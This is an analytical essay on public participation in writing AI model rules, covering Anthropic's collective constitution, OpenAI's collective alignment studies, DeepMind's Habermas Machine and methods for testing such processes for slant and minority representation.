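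Anthropic used one principle from CCAI in a released Claude model. Its *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), released with the models that March, describes a new principle that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had published most of Claude's other principles in May 2023, five months before it announced CCAI.

The principle was a sensible choice. Anthropic's own list had nothing specific on the subject, participants had supported the principle, and the BBQ results suggested a benefit. Anthropic also credits the principle with reducing stereotype bias. But CCAI compared whole constitutions, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from this principle. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution plus the new principle, with everything else unchanged, would have provided better evidence.

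For its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic returned to having its staff write the text instead of building it from a public vote. *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. Readers can therefore comment, but Anthropic decides what to do with their comments.

The way Anthropic uses a constitution has also changed. In 2026, Anthropic described training Claude on documents consistent with the constitution, on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and in a range of reinforcement learning environments. A list of 75 short principles wouldn't be enough for this kind of training. Someone would have to expand "Choose the response that is most creative" into explanations and examples, which would leave even more to interpretation than the rewording in CCAI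 did. But participants could review the examples, which are easier to judge than an abstract principle.

OpenAI had used public input before its 2025 study. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company reported that early findings from its pilots had influenced some changes in that version of the spec.

In CoVal, published in January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues continued the research by using criteria that participants had rated or written in 2025 to build a scoring guide for each of 986 prompts. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. For example, the criteria for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal include both avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and providing relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn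 that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

They then recruited 982 people, including the 685 returning participants, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. They predicted the group's preference better than an individual's, since an individual may disagree with the majority.

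Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare OpenAI's models and did not present the scores as new rules. They state beside their examples that the criteria reflect participants' views, "not OpenAI's". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* reported that the company was investing in public feedback mechanisms "like collective alignment". Neither publication describes a second round in which public input changed the Spec, so the 2026 work is better described as follow-up research than a repeat of the 2025 study.

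### Who should have the final say?

A developer has good reasons to reserve a veto. Letting software write a persuasive message for one imaginary voter may seem harmless to someone who sees only that message, but the same permission could let a campaign send a million voters messages tailored to what the software knows about each of them. OpenAI points out that participants in its study gave individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering such effects on society. They also judged erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

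Making either result binding would also have let about 1,000 unelected people make rules for many millions of users. The company remains responsible if a rule that participants liked causes harm.

Still, OpenAI decided what participants would see. If participants overlooked the danger of political targeting, the company could have explained it, presented arguments on both sides and asked them again. A drop in support would have shown that informed participants agreed with OpenAI, so it wouldn't have needed to overrule them. If support had held, the company could still have refused, but it would have had to acknowledge a disagreement about values. An overlooked risk is therefore a reason to consult participants further as well as a reason for a veto.

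The case against an unrestricted veto is that it lets the company consult the public and then do what it would have done anyway. The company may also have interests that participants don't share. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success. Outsiders can't tell how much such concerns affect a confidential review. These concerns don't obviously explain OpenAI's two refusals, since tailored political content and erotica might both have attracted paying customers.

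An organization that asks for opinions but keeps the decision for itself is running a consultation. Both CCAI and OpenAI's study fit this description, and OpenAI had said openly in 2023 that the results of its grant program wouldn't bind it. Consultation can be useful, as the disability principle shows, but it is a problem when a developer claims it does more than it does. In their memo, Huang and colleagues told policymakers that CCAI increases "accountability". CCAI did make the principles behind an experimental model public, but participants could not make Anthropic use their constitution, or make it explain why it had used only one principle in Claude 3.

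OpenAI came closer to accountability by giving reasons for the proposals it declined. It could go further by publishing every proposal with its level of support, the reviewers' decision and what would change that decision. For erotica, the company might specify how reliably it must be able to identify adults. Participants could then check a year later whether the obstacle remained.

A developer could also give up part of its veto in advance. For example, OpenAI could promise to adopt any guideline change that 70% of a representative sample supported after hearing the objections, unless a panel outside the company judged it unsafe. The company would keep control of the root rules, where mistakes could be most dangerous. A bad guideline would do less damage, because a user who disliked it could ask the model to behave differently.

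## Testing the result for slant

A result is slanted if it systematically favors one side compared with what participants said. Readers can seldom spot this in the text, because a slanted statement can sound balanced. To test CCAI, Anthropic compared the behavior of two trained models. DeepMind's researchers looked for slant in the statements and in how people's opinions changed after reading them.

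### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups, usually of six, and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. In each round, the other members compared a statement by the mediator with one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The researchers' statistical model estimated this share at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%.

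The human mediators were amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), though participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

Popularity is weak evidence of balance, since four people can love a statement that misrepresents the fifth. A panel of 155 raters from outside the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion than those written by trained amateurs. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better. But they saw no significant difference on the two questions most relevant to slant, which were whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly and whether they included the minority's view. The article's abstract nevertheless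 describes the machine's statements as more "unbiased".

### Did groups move closer together?

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. In three sets of experiments, the score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points after people used the machine. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

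When one person in a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement didn't change (−0.5 points, standard error 1), which suggests that the group statement had an effect beyond that of reading other people's opinions. These participants also skipped the round of critiques, so the extra thinking and writing that critiques require could explain some of the difference. That seems less likely because the mediator experiment had no critiques either, and an exploratory analysis found that its groups converged by a similar amount in rounds that the human mediator won. A good group statement may bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it.

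### How much weight minorities had

To measure balance, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between "no" and "yes". They then estimated how far each statement lay toward the minority. In simplified form:

statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the minority's average 0.2. A minority weight (w) of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.58.

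Tessler and colleagues found that in divided groups, where the minority made up 29% of members on average, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques, slightly more than the minority's share of the group.

The measure is rough. Positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. The measure also does not cover reasons, so in the voting-age example, a statement could lie the right distance toward "no" and still leave out the worry about parents and teachers.

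Opinions nevertheless moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority in 20 to 26%. So although the statements gave minority views generous weight, that doesn't mean the process as a whole favored minorities. People may find it easier to join the majority once a statement has acknowledged their objections.

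### Five shifts in the citizens' assembly

The virtual citizens' assembly met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The groups did so on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
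|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum, and more marginal for the other three. Opposition to free childcare from birth also rose, from 33% to 41%, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

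On asylum, support for easier entry grew from a minority to a narrow majority. An official who saw only the final figure could report that a representative sample held this view, although most of its members hadn't held it beforehand. It therefore matters whether other people's arguments or the machine's wording changed participants' minds.

Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, and the fifth was toward national pride, which is usually associated with the right. All five were toward agreeing with the position as worded. The pattern could reflect honest persuasion, a political slant on some topics, or a tendency by the machine to write statements that favor agreement.

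### The test for model bias

Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the language model could explain the shifts. For each group, they calculated the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then checked whether more people moved to "agree" in groups where this share was higher. In simplified form:

share of members who moved to "agree" = a + b × share of statements leaning "agree"

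They estimated b at 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate isn't significantly different from zero (P = 0.152), and they concluded that the statements were "not politically slanted" by the model.

That conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a large one. If every statement about asylum leaned "agree", when only half would have in a balanced process, a b of 0.25 would move an extra 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of members to "agree", about as much as the whole rise in support for easier entry. A b of 0.11 would move 5.5%. If the true value were 0.11, a test this imprecise would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

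The test can also miss a slant that all groups share, because it compares groups with each other. If 80% of the statements leaned "agree" in every group, and this persuaded 12% of members, no group would have a lower share to serve as a comparison. The effect would be counted in a, the part of the equation that is the same for everyone, and would look just like honest persuasion. Comparing different questions might help if the machine leaned "agree" on some and "disagree" on others, but nine questions are very few for this.

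The test could also miss a slant in the reasons a statement gives. A statement can lie exactly in the middle of the line while giving two vivid reasons for easier entry and one dull reason against it. The line comes from another language model, which might have the same bias as the tool about what sounds neutral.

Other results count against a strong political slant. In the earlier experiments, 96% of statements fell within the range of the group members' opinions. A machine with a general left-wing slant would probably have increased support for free childcare too, and wouldn't have increased support for national pride. A mild tendency toward "yes" is harder to rule out, because it would fit all five shifts.

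### What a better test would need

Researchers could start with the data that DeepMind released. For each assembly question, they could calculate the average share of statements leaning "agree", instead of looking only at differences between groups. Even fair statements won't fall on each side of the median exactly half the time, so researchers would need a benchmark, such as statements written by people from the same sets of opinions. If the machine's statements leaned further toward "agree" than the human ones, that would be evidence of a slant common to all groups.

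Reversing the question for half the groups would distinguish a political slant from a tendency toward "yes". One half would discuss whether to make entry easier for asylum seekers, and the other half whether to make it harder. A machine biased toward "yes" would push the two halves in opposite directions on asylum policy.

Random assignment would give the strongest evidence. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) randomly assigned Republicans and Democrats to a liberal-biased, conservative-biased or neutral language model, without telling them which they had. A similar experiment on mediation would randomly assign groups to the original machine, versions deliberately tilted in each direction, or human mediators. Researchers would need about 270 people for each type of mediator to have an 80% chance of telling 39% support from 51%, and somewhat more in practice because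 members of a group influence each other. DeepMind's earlier experiments involved far more people than this in total, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a newer experiment, had the kind of control group that the assembly lacked. Some participants prepared for a group discussion with an AI that guided their reflection, while others used a static version or were in a control group. Opinions moved in the same direction on average in all three conditions, and by similar amounts (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). The researchers took this as a sign that the AI wasn't steering people. Their design could have revealed a slant that affected everyone who used the AI, which DeepMind's test could not have done. But this AI helped individuals prepare, whereas the Habermas Machine writes the text that a group adopts, so the experiment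 isn't a replication of DeepMind's work.

### Minority opinions in large consultations

DeepMind tested groups of up to five, but a public consultation may receive thousands of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize larger sets of opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, including how well it reflected their perspective. The team used these ratings to train a judge model, which scored the 18 models' summaries against individual opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

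The researchers defined minorities in two ways. In one, they collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The team also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average. When the team selected opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001, so group size didn't explain the difference. The gap for unusual opinions ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so an operator couldn't avoid it by switching to another of them.

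The judge's scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the scale used in training. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used to rate summaries, and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points. The average gap is small for any one person, but it consistently disadvantages people with unusual views.

The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person felt in the minority for being unsure about tariffs, though many others were unsure too. Another made the unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. An operator that checks for only one kind of minority could easily miss the other.

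Part of the gap may come from the judge model. Its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The judge may sometimes miss an unusual opinion that the summary does mention. The team could check this by asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

Some gap is also reasonable, because a summary of 1,000 opinions can't give one person's argument about race as much space as a common worry about prices. Omitting an objection that one person in ten raised would be a clearer failure. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite this research when they call preserving minority perspectives "a non-trivial demand" on AI summaries.

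These results are compatible with the minority weight of 0.29 in DeepMind's experiments. DeepMind measured how far a statement lay toward the minority's side, while the later study measured how well a summary covered what a person had written. The 18 models also worked without a simulated election or a round of critiques, either of which might have helped.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes a way to use the machine with larger groups. An operator could divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the statements ten at a time until one is left. Anyone could read the statements at each level and see where an opinion had disappeared. But a view shared by 100 of the 1,000 people might have just one supporter at each table. If every table's statement leaves it out, the view never reaches the next level.

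### Process cards and system cards

Outsiders can test for slant only if the operator keeps good records. OpenAI encouraged its ten grant teams to document their work in process cards, which describe the design of a process, and run reports, which describe a particular use of it. OpenAI intended these documents to help the teams improve and combine their prototypes, but they could also help an outside reviewer.

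Social Protocols' *Process Card*, which a team outside the grant program filled in for a fact-checking algorithm, has headings, for example, for inputs, outputs, assumptions, limitations and evaluations. The most useful heading for detecting slant is "Parameters", where the team should list whatever might change between runs. A card for CCAI could have listed the screening questions, the seed statements, the minimum number of votes and the consensus cutoff on a single page. A run report could have added how many statements the moderators removed for each reason.

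However, a card is only as good as its answers. Under "Parameters", Social Protocols wrote that its process had no variants and no configuration, but also mentioned random starting values and settings that the algorithm learns. An operator may not notice that something was a choice, or may not think it worth listing.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a more detailed framework. They sort decisions into "democracy levels" according to how much power an organization gives up:

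- **L0:** The organization decides alone.
- **L1:** A public process informs its decision.
- **L2:** The process produces a specific decision, which takes effect unless the organization amends or vetoes it by a method set in advance.
- **L3:** The decision is binding.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions.
- **L5:** The public system also controls when and how such processes run.

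They place CCAI at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for removing duplicates, rewording statements, and accepting or rejecting the result.

A process can reach a high level and still be slanted, and a slanted process does more harm when its result is binding. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving power to processes that aren't good enough, so they combine the levels with a "democratic system card", a set of questions about the quality of the process, the organization's commitment to the result and the public's trust in it.

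The framework's example card for the Habermas Machine covers only the quality of the process. It rates the machine as "moderately legible" because outsiders can follow the steps and read the statement but can't easily check how the models weighed each opinion, and would mostly have to trust the published research. Michiel Bakker, who worked on the machine, also co-wrote the framework, so this assessment isn't entirely independent.

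The card also warns that nobody has fully tested the machine against manipulation. A participant might gain influence by expressing an extreme opinion, and a coordinated group could submit biased opinions. DeepMind could test whether exaggeration works by running the machine twice on the same group. In the second run, one opponent of lowering the voting age to 16 would write that it would destroy democracy, while everyone else's opinion stayed the same. If the statement moved substantially toward the exaggerated opinion, participants would have a reason to exaggerate.

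### How to check a result

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people must be able to trace an outcome to the deliberation that produced it. Zaghouani draws a similar lesson from critics of the Habermas Machine: approval isn't enough, and participants also need to be able to challenge how a statement represents them. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down exactly what the operator claims, such as "both groups support these principles".
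2. Choose a few sentences that people might dispute and trace each one back to participants' own words.
3. Compare how people on each side rated the final text. An average approval of 80% could mean that four members approve fully and the fifth not at all.
4. Change one choice, keep everything else the same, and produce the result again.
5. Compare the difference with what chance alone would produce.

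*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows that the fourth step can trace a slant to a single instruction. The researchers found a pro-life bias in claims that Grok, xAI's model, generated as context. They then generated claims again, leaving out one of Grok's guidelines each time. One guideline significantly increased both of their measures of bias, and without it neither measure showed a significant bias.

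The fifth step prevents false alarms. Suppose a reviewer recounts CCAI's votes with a different formula and 12 of the winning statements change. This may be less serious than it sounds, because many statements scored close to the cutoff. The reviewer should also draw random samples of voters from the existing data and recount them with the original formula. If changing only the sample usually changes 10 statements, the choice of formula matters little more than who happened to take part.

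The table lists what to ask for at each stage.

| Stage | Records to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and questions | Exact instructions to participants, and excluded topics | The operator dropped the most disputed topics and then reported broad agreement |
| Recruitment | Screening questions, pass rates and dropouts | People who failed the screen or left early held different views |
| Moderation | Every removed or reworded statement, with the reason | Moderators removed one side's statements more often |
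| Drafting and ranking | All drafts, with predicted and actual votes | No draft took one side's position, or predictions were worse for that side |
| Counting | Raw votes, the formula, and when the operator set any cutoff | An equally reasonable rule reverses the result |
| Rewriting | The original statements behind each sentence | People no longer recognize their own view |
| Use by the developer | Every proposal, with the decision and the reason | The developer adopted only what it had already planned |

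Few operators record why participants leave. In *Democratic Process Analysis Questions*, Edelman suggests asking them whether they were confused, lost motivation or dropped out. If people who disliked the early statements left before the final vote, approval would rise without anyone changing their mind.

Reviewers can already test some of these choices. They can recount CCAI's public votes with different opinion groups, formulas and cutoffs, and other editors could turn the same winning statements into principles. Using OpenAI's released responses, they could replace the Model Spec Ranker with another company's model. With DeepMind's data, they can recount participants' rankings or repeat the bias test with a different embedding model. Outsiders have already used some of this material. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* sorted the machine's statements into eight sets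 of about 70, one for each topic, to study how ambiguous they were.

Choices about recruitment, screening and seed statements are harder to check because they determined which data exist, so testing them requires new participants. Operators should also save rejected statements and the drafts that lost, because a reviewer can't recover deleted opinions, even though scores can be recalculated years later.

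A warning sign is a reason to look further, but it may have an innocent explanation. For example, moderators might remove more statements from one side because that side submitted more duplicates. To check, the operator could give the removed statements to new moderators who include supporters of each side and don't know the original decisions. If the new moderators would have kept many of one side's statements and few of the other's, the operator should put the missing statements to a vote and publish the new result beside the old one.
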